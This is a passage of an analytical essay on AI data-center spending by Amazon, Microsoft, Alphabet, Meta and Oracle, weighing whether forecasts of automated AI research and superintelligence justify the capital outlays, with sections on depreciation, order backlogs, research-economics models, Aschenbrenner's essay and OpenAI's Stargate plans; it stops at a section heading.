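# Superintelligence as a Reason for Spending on AI Data Centers

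## Who is spending on AI data centers, how much, and the terms used

An AI data center is a large building full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Four American companies spend the most on them: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' quarterly reports and puts their capital spending for 2026 at $720 to $740 billion, most of it for AI. In 2024 they spent about $250 billion.

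The companies and their backers give two kinds of reason for the spending. The first is that customers want to rent more computing than the companies can supply. The second is that AI will soon do AI research itself, improve quickly, and become far more capable than people, which would make a large stock of computers worth much more than today's sales would justify. Many executives give both reasons, but one could be right and the other wrong, so spending that makes sense for one reason may be wasted if only the other holds.

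### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from chemistry to law. A program that only beats every human at chess doesn't count. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, uses the term artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower standard, met by AI that matches humans at most intellectual or economically valuable work. This is roughly the ability to do nearly any office job as well as a competent remote colleague. Companies define AGI differently, so their executives' forecasts of it may not be comparable.

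Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. An assistant that writes whatever code a researcher asks for automates part of this work, while a system that thinks up a new training method, tries it on a small model and decides from the results whether to try it on a big one automates all of it. If the resulting better model does the next round of research, and people do less of the work each time, the process becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI could take over much of the research without improvements coming faster and faster, for instance if each one is harder to find than the last.

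Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A developer that rents ten thousand chips for a month to train a model is buying compute, and so, indirectly, is anyone who pays for a chatbot. A compute commitment is a promise to buy or rent compute in future years, such as five years' use of an unfinished data center. The buyer can cancel some of these contracts but not others.

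Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Accountants charge it against profit over several years. A $6 million rack of servers with a six-year life uses $6 million of cash at once but reduces profit by only $1 million a year, so a company can report healthy earnings while its cash runs down. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Alphabet earned $26.2 billion, but its free cash flow (the cash left from running the business after capital spending) was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

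A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centers. The term usually refers to the four companies above, and often also to Oracle, a business-software company that has invested heavily in renting out AI capacity.

### How the money moves

In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella says Volkswagen plans to give Microsoft's Copilot assistant to more than 330,000 employees. Volkswagen pays Microsoft, whose products partly use models from outside AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers also sell to customers directly, and they rent much of their compute from Microsoft and its rivals. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia and AMD or design their own, and they build or lease their data centers. They sometimes rent from each other too. Alphabet warned in July that it was supplementing its own capacity with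 more expensive outside cloud services, according to S&P Global (2026).

Some of these companies also invest in their own customers and suppliers. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the same quarter that it sold customers access to Anthropic's models (Microsoft, 2026). It has also invested in OpenAI, one of its largest cloud customers. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Alphabet's quarterly filing, that $16.8 billion of Alphabet's order book comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google is a minority owner. A big order from a company that the seller partly owns is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated customer such as Volkswagen.

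Shareholders and lenders pay for whatever revenue from customers doesn't cover. The big four used to build entirely out of their own profits, with plenty left over. Their combined free cash flow was still $209 billion in the year to September 2025. A year later it was $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and Rijo reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

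Oracle relies much more on outside funding for its size. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in its financial year to May 2026, and planned to raise about $40 billion more in the following year. By the end of the first quarter of that following year, it had sold $20 billion of new stock. Some of its customers also provide financing by prepaying for hardware or agreeing to supply their own, with a total value of $75 billion.

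### What each company spends

The companies don't all count the same things. Amazon's figure includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In the third quarter, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about $51 billion of a total of $79 billion. Meta includes the principal it pays on certain leases (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*). Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their annual results cover parts of two calendar years. The table's figures for earlier spending come from Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* and Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

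| Company | Earlier figures | Latest for 2026 | 2027 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn in 2025 | about $220bn | "meaningfully more" | D'Innocenzio; Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet | $52.5bn in 2024; forecast of $91–93bn for 2025 | $195–205bn | a significant increase | Reuters; Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | more than $145bn in the year to June 2026 | about $170bn | faster spending from January to June | Constellation Research; Microsoft |
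| Meta | about $19bn in the third quarter of 2025 | $135–145bn | no dollar figure | Fitzgerald |
| Oracle | forecast of about $35bn for the year to May 2026, made in September 2025 | the same year's forecast, raised to about $50bn in December 2025 | about $40bn of new debt and equity in the year to May 2027 | Oracle; Oracle |

Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars from the big four is likely in 2027, unless the AI market slows.

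Press totals for 2026 range from about $700 billion to about $800 billion, mostly because their dates and definitions differ. The forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were giving just before their July results, plus Meta's January range, total $685 to $715 billion. The four companies' October forecasts total $720 to $740 billion. Adding $50 billion for Oracle and reversing an accounting change that Microsoft made in July raises that to $785 to $805 billion.

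That accounting change deserves a moment, because it made $15 billion vanish without anyone cancelling anything. Accountants treat a lease as a purchase, and count it in capital spending, when the tenant will use up most of the building's life. They call this a finance lease. Any other lease is an operating lease, which is just rent. In July Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its buildings last from 15 years to 25. A fifteen-year lease on a building that lasts fifteen years looks like a purchase, but on a building that lasts twenty-five it looks more like renting. So some future leases dropped out of the count, and Microsoft's forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion while, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, the actual investment stayed the same. (The later cut to $170 billion was a real delay: outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.)

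Rising prices also make the spending figures harder to interpret. When Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, chief executive Andy Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. A good part of the extra $20 billion therefore covers higher prices rather than more computers.

### What a gigawatt costs, and how long it lasts

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, usually in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Microsoft told investors in July that it had added a gigawatt in three months. Its capital spending that quarter was $41 billion, which suggests about $40 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is rough because some of the money went on ordinary cloud equipment, some of the capacity may be rented, and chips bought in the spring may sit in buildings paid for a year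 earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave investors a higher figure of $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt in August 2025, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. A range of $40 to $60 billion per gigawatt seems reasonable.

Most of the spending goes on equipment. Servers and networking gear took about 65% of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter, and data centers took the rest. At Microsoft, short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up two-thirds of capital spending in the spring and three-quarters in the summer.

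Data center equipment loses its value much faster than the buildings do. Alphabet gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years, and its data centers seven to forty. Suppose a gigawatt costs $41 billion, with two-thirds spent on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last twenty-five. The equipment then loses about $4.6 billion in value a year and the buildings a little over $0.5 billion. The total is about $5 billion a year, nine-tenths of it from the equipment, before electricity, staff or interest. Useful lives are management's estimates and can change, as Microsoft's did for its buildings, and a chip can lose its commercial value well before it breaks.

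If chips have a useful life of six years, a company that buys them in 2026 has until about 2032 to earn back what it spent. If AI takes over AI research in 2028, the company can use those chips to run it. If that happens in 2035, the company will probably have scrapped them, and only the buildings and power connections will remain from the original investment. An investor who is confident that superintelligence is coming, but vague about when, therefore has a decent reason to buy land but not much reason to buy chips.

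### Spent, committed and announced

"Spent" refers to money a company has already paid out, which later events can't undo. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026.

Commitments, meaning money a company has signed for but not yet paid, are far larger than current spending. At the end of September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending forecast for the whole of 2026. Rijo reports from the same filing that Alphabet also had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun, and had given $98.5 billion of guarantees covering other companies' data centers and power equipment. These figures don't add up to a total for AI spending, because the purchase commitments include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and Alphabet pays out on the guarantees only if someone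 else fails to pay. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not begun, up from $196.6 billion, according to Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)*. Only the finance leases among them will count as capital spending, on the day they start; the rest are operating leases.

Meta's arrangement for data center projects in Louisiana and Texas falls partly into each category. Meta owns 20% of the projects, which are expected to cost $41 billion. It has promised to contribute its share of that cost and will start paying rent on the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

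Announced spending is an even looser category. It includes plans such as Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, and companies' own forecasts, which they don't have to meet. To reach even the bottom of its forecast range for 2026, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter. Its highest quarterly spending so far was $51 billion, in the third quarter.

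Totals across the industry can also count the same computers several times. When an AI developer agrees to rent a gigawatt of capacity, the deal is counted in both the developer's commitments and the cloud company's order book. The cloud company then orders the chips, which adds a purchase commitment of its own. Newspapers may report all three figures for the same gigawatt.

### Sales already in view

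Order backlogs are the best evidence that the spending is a response to ordinary demand. At the end of September, Microsoft's business customers had signed for $677 billion of services it had not yet delivered. Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion. AWS's was $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, and Oracle's was $664 billion, according to Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) Q1 2027 (USD)*. Together these backlogs total almost $2.5 trillion, more than three years of the big four's capital spending at the 2026 rate. Current sales are growing fast too. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue rose 39.3% over the year, to an annual rate of $184 billion.

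Much of the growth in Microsoft's backlog of contracts, however, came from OpenAI. The backlog grew 84% in the year to June, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. OpenAI will have to pay for its contracts with money from future customers or investors, and how much investors provide may depend on what they think AI will soon become. Microsoft's expected sales to OpenAI may therefore depend on a bet on superintelligence by OpenAI or its investors. Microsoft's existing business depends less on OpenAI than its backlog growth does, since nearly 90% of its cloud revenue that year came from customers other than the leading model developers.

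Meta's reason for building data centers is less clear. It earns its money mainly from advertising, and in the third quarter its revenue rose 26% while its costs rose 68%. Announcing those results, Meta (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on progress toward "personal superintelligence for everyone" and on the strength of the core business, either of which could be the reason for the data centers. It is also unclear how much of the industry's spending depends on superintelligence and how much on sales that companies can already foresee.

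## How a forecast of automated AI research becomes a case for buying computers

The argument that superintelligence justifies building data centers has five premises: more compute produces better models; better models can do AI research; these automated researchers need compute, both to run on and to experiment with; their gains compound, so progress speeds up; and whoever owns the compute captures much of the value. An investor who accepts all five has a reason to buy computers that today's customers wouldn't pay for, but one weak premise removes most of that reason.

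### What each premise needs

More compute has produced better models for over a decade, and the argument depends on this continuing at much higher cost. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, projects that training clusters will cost more than $100 billion by 2030 if current trends continue. Epoch AI thinks developers can get around shortages of data and power, and that AI revenue, if it kept growing at its recent rate, would justify the cost.

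But training a finished model takes little of a developer's compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Anthropic had roughly two gigawatts. So most of the need for new data centers has to come from research and serving customers.

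AI research is a good candidate for automation because researchers do it on computers and can often measure the result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. (Some of the paper's authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI.) The argument requires that share to approach 100%, or at least to keep rising fast, because the work people still have to do limits how fast research can go. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that a model may write far more code than a person, but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive", because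 its judgment is worse and it can't check its own work well enough.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on, and developers already pay for this on a small scale. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. That would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

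Yet running the automated researchers may not take many new data centers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of a researcher's work. That is enough for 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would take no more compute to run than today's models, which is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, the case for building more data centers has to rest mainly on the compute needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only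 10%.

Whether the gains compound depends on whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists summarise this in a number called r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

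Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, the average of these estimates implies that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. But the estimates are shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from better hardware.

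Other calculations put AI progress closer to the point where it sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues find that it would reach that point if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents came out at 9%, though it has been growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI needs too much compute for each task, it soon runs out of chips, and any tasks it can't do have to wait for people. With compute and the number of human researchers fixed, progress took off in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the work per chip was usually the limit.

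Finally, the argument only works if the owner of the computers is the one who profits. I think this is the weakest premise for a cloud company, but it is much stronger for an AI developer.

Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 to $15 million a megawatt per year, while Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million a megawatt. The AI developer keeps most of the difference, and he thinks its customers gain even more. Data center builders usually sign a tenant before construction because lenders want one, which fixes their price years ahead. If AI automates research in the third year of a five-year lease, the tenant keeps the gain because the rent is already set. Unlike most builders, Meta and SpaceX build without waiting for a customer. SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google at $25 to $40 million a megawatt. But chip and memory makers can raise their prices too, and governments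 can stop a developer from releasing its best model.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the whole argument together in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

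The chapter on the intelligence explosion, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with a 1965 argument by I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, when developers would have enough chips to run perhaps 100 million automated researchers. Algorithms were already getting about three times more efficient each year. He thought the automated researchers could fit ten years of this progress into one, a 100,000-fold gain, about as big a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He allowed a year or two to automate the last parts of the job, and expected a tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

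In another chapter, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to grow about threefold a year, from roughly 100 megawatts in 2024 to a gigawatt in 2026, and to cost a trillion dollars by around 2030. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also lists his forecast of a corporate bond sale worth many hundreds of billions of dollars. Alphabet's $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter of 2026 is far less than that.

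His forecast of about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 was too low. The big four alone now expect to spend $720 to $740 billion, most of it on AI, and Dylan Patel puts the worldwide figure at a little over $1 trillion. He seems to have overestimated the size of single training runs, since Mythos used less than a fifth of the gigawatt he expected. Developers got even more compute than he forecast, but they spread it over many experiments and customers.

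Aschenbrenner's capability forecasts have held up fairly well so far. He predicted that AI would master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two of models, and Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. The date he forecast for automated research is still a year away, but it looks somewhat early. Chan and colleagues say that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and they tentatively extrapolate that AI will do months-long research projects by mid-2028. None of this tests the intelligence explosion itself, which Aschenbrenner dated to 2027 or later.

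### What a gigawatt has to earn

An investor can put both reasons for building into one condition:

p × (captured payoff) + PV(ordinary profit) ≥ cost

PV is present value, or what future money is worth today. To an investor who requires a 10% return, $110 next year is worth $100 now. The captured payoff is the present value of the extra profit the owner would make if AI automated AI research. The probability p is the chance that all the conditions for this payoff are met while the machines still work. An optimist who gives each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, still gets a p of only about 17%.

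A hypothetical one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion and lasts five years. Renting it to ordinary customers brings in an operating profit of $9 billion a year before depreciation. At a 10% required return, five years of that profit are worth about $34 billion today, which leaves the investor $16 billion short. If the extra payoff has a 10% chance of occurring, it must have a present value of at least $159 billion to make up the difference.

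The date matters as much as the probability. The table shows how much profit the gigawatt would have to earn in each of its remaining years beyond the ordinary $9 billion.

| When automation arrives | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $42bn a year | $17bn | $8bn |
| After two years | $77bn | $31bn | $15bn |
| After three years | $122bn | $49bn | $24bn |
| After four years | $256bn | $102bn | $51bn |
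| After five years or more | impossible | impossible | impossible |

For comparison, Anthropic's best revenue is $50 million a megawatt, or $50 billion a gigawatt, and Dylan Patel thinks developers might reach $70 or $80 billion a gigawatt by the end of 2027. These figures are before costs. An investor with a p of 10% who expects automation in three years is therefore counting on more than even a very bullish analyst forecasts, but the same bet looks reasonable at a p of 50%.

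The argument fails completely in the bottom row. The chips have worn out by then, so the investor loses $16 billion even if superintelligence was certain. The loss would be smaller if the building and the power connection made up a third of the cost, lasted 25 years, and were still wanted as a data center after the first five. Their remaining value would then be worth about $8 billion today, which would halve the payoff needed at a p of 10%, to about $76 billion.

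The gigawatt would also break even without superintelligence if its ordinary profit were $13.2 billion a year instead of $9 billion. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel put the rent on a gigawatt at about $10 billion a year, which isn't enough. His August range goes up to $15 billion, which would be nearly enough if running costs were $2 billion. At the prices SpaceX has charged, the owner would do very well even without superintelligence. So whether a builder needs the forecast to justify the spending depends on a fairly small difference in rents.

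The payoff also has to come from the additional gigawatt being bought. A developer that already has five gigawatts might automate research without a sixth, in which case the sixth is worth only the time it saves or the rivals it keeps out. Fear of losing the race can make those benefits seem large.

### Can ideas replace computers?

New data centers would matter less if researchers' ideas can replace compute, because AI could then improve itself on existing machines through better algorithms, data and training methods. The research organisation Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, and notes that the pace of manufacturing wouldn't limit it. New data centers could still give a developer a head start, but only if they were ready in time. Companies take years to build them, and the whole acceleration might take 17 months.

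If ideas are worth little until someone tests them on a large machine, then data centers matter a great deal. But millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use one, and research could progress little faster than new data centers are built.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is closer to the truth. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at the rate

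dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F is research effort, which combines research compute K with human or AI labor L. The exponent φ measures how much harder or easier it gets to find ideas as algorithms improve, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. The crucial number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. When σ is above 1, more labor can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion on fixed hardware is possible if φ + λ is above 1. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually prevents an explosion unless φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

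They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because chips got much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. Relative to a researcher's time, a calculation became cheaper and a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.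 Companies put a growing share of their money into compute throughout. If calculations are the useful input, that looks like replacing researchers with compute as it got cheaper, but if experiments are, it looks like spending more on something researchers couldn't replace.

The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, many of the wages are estimates, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, whereas the later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments used nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The results wouldn't change if the assumed ratio was always wrong by the same factor. But if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both versions could be wrong, and the experiments version could be badly wrong because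 it treats the number of frontier experiments as constant.

No later estimate has resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't settle the question either, because his model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Two of the researchers on the Cunningham paper, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, say that shortages of data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fade, but that the evidence for any of these isn't overwhelming.

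In 2024, Aschenbrenner called compute for experiments probably the most important bottleneck in automated AI research. But he argued that automated researchers would use it at least ten times more effectively by avoiding bugs, predicting many results without running the experiment, and testing ideas on small models first. He pointed out that the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight chips and a few days to train. He also expected every gain in training efficiency to free up compute for more experiments.

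That last point fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, but they also make the largest models more powerful for the same money, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu note. The disagreement is about how far researchers can trust small experiments. Aschenbrenner credits the best objection to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading developers' models if extra researchers speed up progress so much. One explanation would be that universities are short of compute.

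The case for building data centers is strongest between two extremes, where better ideas multiply what a machine can do without making it unnecessary. If ideas easily replace compute, automation could come soon, but an extra gigawatt would add little to it. At the other extreme, where ideas can't replace compute, an extra gigawatt would add a lot, but the feedback loop would run slowly and might pay off only after today's chips are gone. Aschenbrenner's tenfold guess falls between these extremes, but nobody has yet measured whether it is right.

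### Moving compute from customers to research

Dylan Patel expects developers to act on the argument by giving customers a smaller share of their compute as recursive self-improvement gets closer, though he says most people expect that share to grow. By his account, developers now use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% to develop finished models and 40% to serve customers. He thinks a megawatt used to improve AI will add more to future profits than it could earn immediately from customers, even as those immediate earnings rise. On this view, developers would serve customers mainly to pay for more research.

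He thinks the shift has already begun. Anthropic kept adding more compute each month in 2026, but after a surge its monthly revenue gains levelled off, so he infers that more of the new compute was going to research. This is weak evidence, because revenue growth can slow for other reasons. One that he mentions is that developers were holding back their best models, which made rival models more competitive.

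A developer that pays for compute out of its own revenue can also move only so much of it away from serving customers. If compute costs $10 to $15 million a megawatt and each megawatt that serves customers brings in $50 million, the developer needs 20% to 30% of its compute serving customers just to pay for all of it, before salaries. It could therefore afford to go below 40%, but not far below. Dylan Patel expects both revenue per megawatt and rents to rise, which would push that minimum in opposite directions. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the world's new compute in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, and says they would have to pay $25 to $50 million a megawatt to get 70% in 2028. At $100 million of revenue a megawatt, they would need 25% to 50% of their compute serving customers to cover that rent, so they might not be able to afford the shift he predicts.

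Outside investors could cover the gap if they were willing. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the example of a publicly traded developer with 20 gigawatts of capacity that moves another 10% of it to training. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion of revenue a year, the developer's shareholders would give up $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel replied that executives and boards would choose to build AGI anyway, because they expect it to be far more profitable.

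A cloud company would find the change hard to see at first, because its tenant would pay the same rent and keep the same machines busy while doing less work for paying customers. High utilisation would be weaker evidence of ordinary demand, and the tenant's ability to keep paying rent would depend more on whether the research produced a return.

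## Stargate and OpenAI's plan for 30 gigawatts

OpenAI uses far more data centers than it owns. In January 2025 it announced a plan for its partners to build $500 billion worth of them, and by October its commitments had grown to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI is a good test of the argument for building ahead of demand because, as a tenant, it would keep most of the gains if AI automated AI research, and it has published dates by which it hopes to automate that research.

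### The launch at the White House

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the first equity would come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, became chairman.

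That afternoon Son stood beside President Trump with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman. The table shows the written announcement alongside each man's remarks, as transcribed by The Singju Post.

| | Jobs | Medicine | America and its rivals | AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written announcement | hundreds of thousands | no | American leadership, national security | AGI |
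| Trump | over 100,000 | asked Altman about it | keeping the technology out of China's hands | no |
| Ellison | no | health records, cancer tests and vaccines | no | no |
| Son | no | no | a "golden age" for America | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Altman | hundreds of thousands | faster cures, when Trump asked | building AGI in the United States | AGI |

Only Son mentioned superintelligence. He said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. Ellison talked mostly about cancer, without explaining why the work would require $500 billion worth of computers. He described a blood test that finds tumors early, followed by a vaccine designed for the individual patient and made in about 48 hours.

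None of the four said that customers were waiting for compute, which later became OpenAI's usual explanation. The closest statement in the written announcement is a line about using more of Microsoft's cloud to train models and deliver products.

Son also told Trump that the partners wouldn't have gone ahead if he had lost the election. But Ellison had just said that the first data centers, in Texas, were already under construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of that work to the second quarter of 2024. That was before the election, so at least the first site didn't depend on who won. The reasons people give at a White House launch are weak evidence of why they decided to build.

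### What Son told SoftBank's shareholders

Son had already made a much bolder case to SoftBank's shareholders at their annual meeting in June 2024, when he said that AI ten thousand times smarter than people could arrive in about ten years and that he believed he had been born to bring it about. At the 2025 meeting he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform company of the superintelligence era within a decade. He compared this with the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in markets where the winner takes nearly everything.

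The comparison matters because it adds the premise that the investor will capture the value, which a company that only rents out computing capacity can't assume. SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in OpenAI's profits as well as collect rent.

Son's forecast of superintelligence in 2034 or 2035 supports SoftBank's investment in OpenAI shares, which don't wear out, better than its investment in the chips it will own at two Stargate sites. Chips installed in 2027 would have to pay for themselves through ordinary sales before superintelligence arrived.

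### From one site to 30 gigawatts

In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and one elsewhere in the Midwest that it had not yet named. It had also been signing contracts with cloud companies and chip makers outside the original venture.

Altman said in a livestream on 28 October with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had commitments for a little over 30 gigawatts, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years (OpenAI, 2025). That is about $47 billion per gigawatt. If it covers five years of use, the cost is a little over $9 million per megawatt per year, slightly less than the $10 to $15 million that Dylan Patel gives as the going rate.

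Altman also said that OpenAI wanted to be able to add a gigawatt of capacity every week, though it had not committed to this. It wanted to do so at about $20 billion a gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life, less than half what it was then paying. Even at that price, a year's construction would cost about $1 trillion.

Earlier in the same broadcast, Pachocki said OpenAI hoped to have AI research "interns" by September 2026 and a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The interns would use a lot of compute to meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, while the later system could carry out larger research projects on its own. He also thought superintelligence could be less than ten years away.

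Both men hedged these goals. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called them plausible, but said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". He preferred the March 2028 goal to a forecast of AGI because people use that term for many different things. When he mentioned recursive self-improvement by name, he described it as a stage that developers should study together before entering, not as a source of revenue.

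### Did the automated researcher need the 30 gigawatts?

OpenAI never said that it did. Altman linked the two plans in a couple of places, but more loosely than their joint presentation suggests.

The more direct one came while he was showing a video of the Texas site. He said OpenAI wanted to build faster and more cheaply so that it could deliver the infrastructure "that the research roadmap requires" and that people's use of AI would need. He didn't say how much infrastructure the research required.

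Altman also made the link in the opposite direction, saying that if Pachocki's research succeeded and people wanted to use the results, OpenAI would need much more than 30 gigawatts. He said the 30 gigawatts reflected what OpenAI could afford, given the revenue growth it expected and its ability to raise capital. The automated researcher was therefore a reason for the next plan, for a gigawatt a week.

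OpenAI could probably reach the first goal with a small part of the 30 gigawatts. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The Texas site at Abilene is designed for about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 1.2 gigawatts, or 3 kilowatts per chip including cooling and everything else. At that rate, 200,000 to 900,000 chips would need 0.6 to 2.7 gigawatts, at most 9% of the 30.

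OpenAI's goal of creating an automated researcher by March 2028 might need far more capacity, but most of the 30 gigawatts won't exist by then. Epoch AI expects five of the seven Stargate sites it tracks to be complete only in the fourth quarter of 2028, though some of their buildings should open earlier. OpenAI can't have been counting on all 30 gigawatts to create the researcher, because it planned to create it before they were all built.

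This order makes the bet better than it looks, because chips that start running in late 2028 would have nearly all their useful life left if OpenAI met its goal. If the research was clearly failing by then, OpenAI might be able to renegotiate or shrink some of the later purchases, though it would still owe a great deal under the contracts it couldn't get out of.

### How Altman said OpenAI would pay

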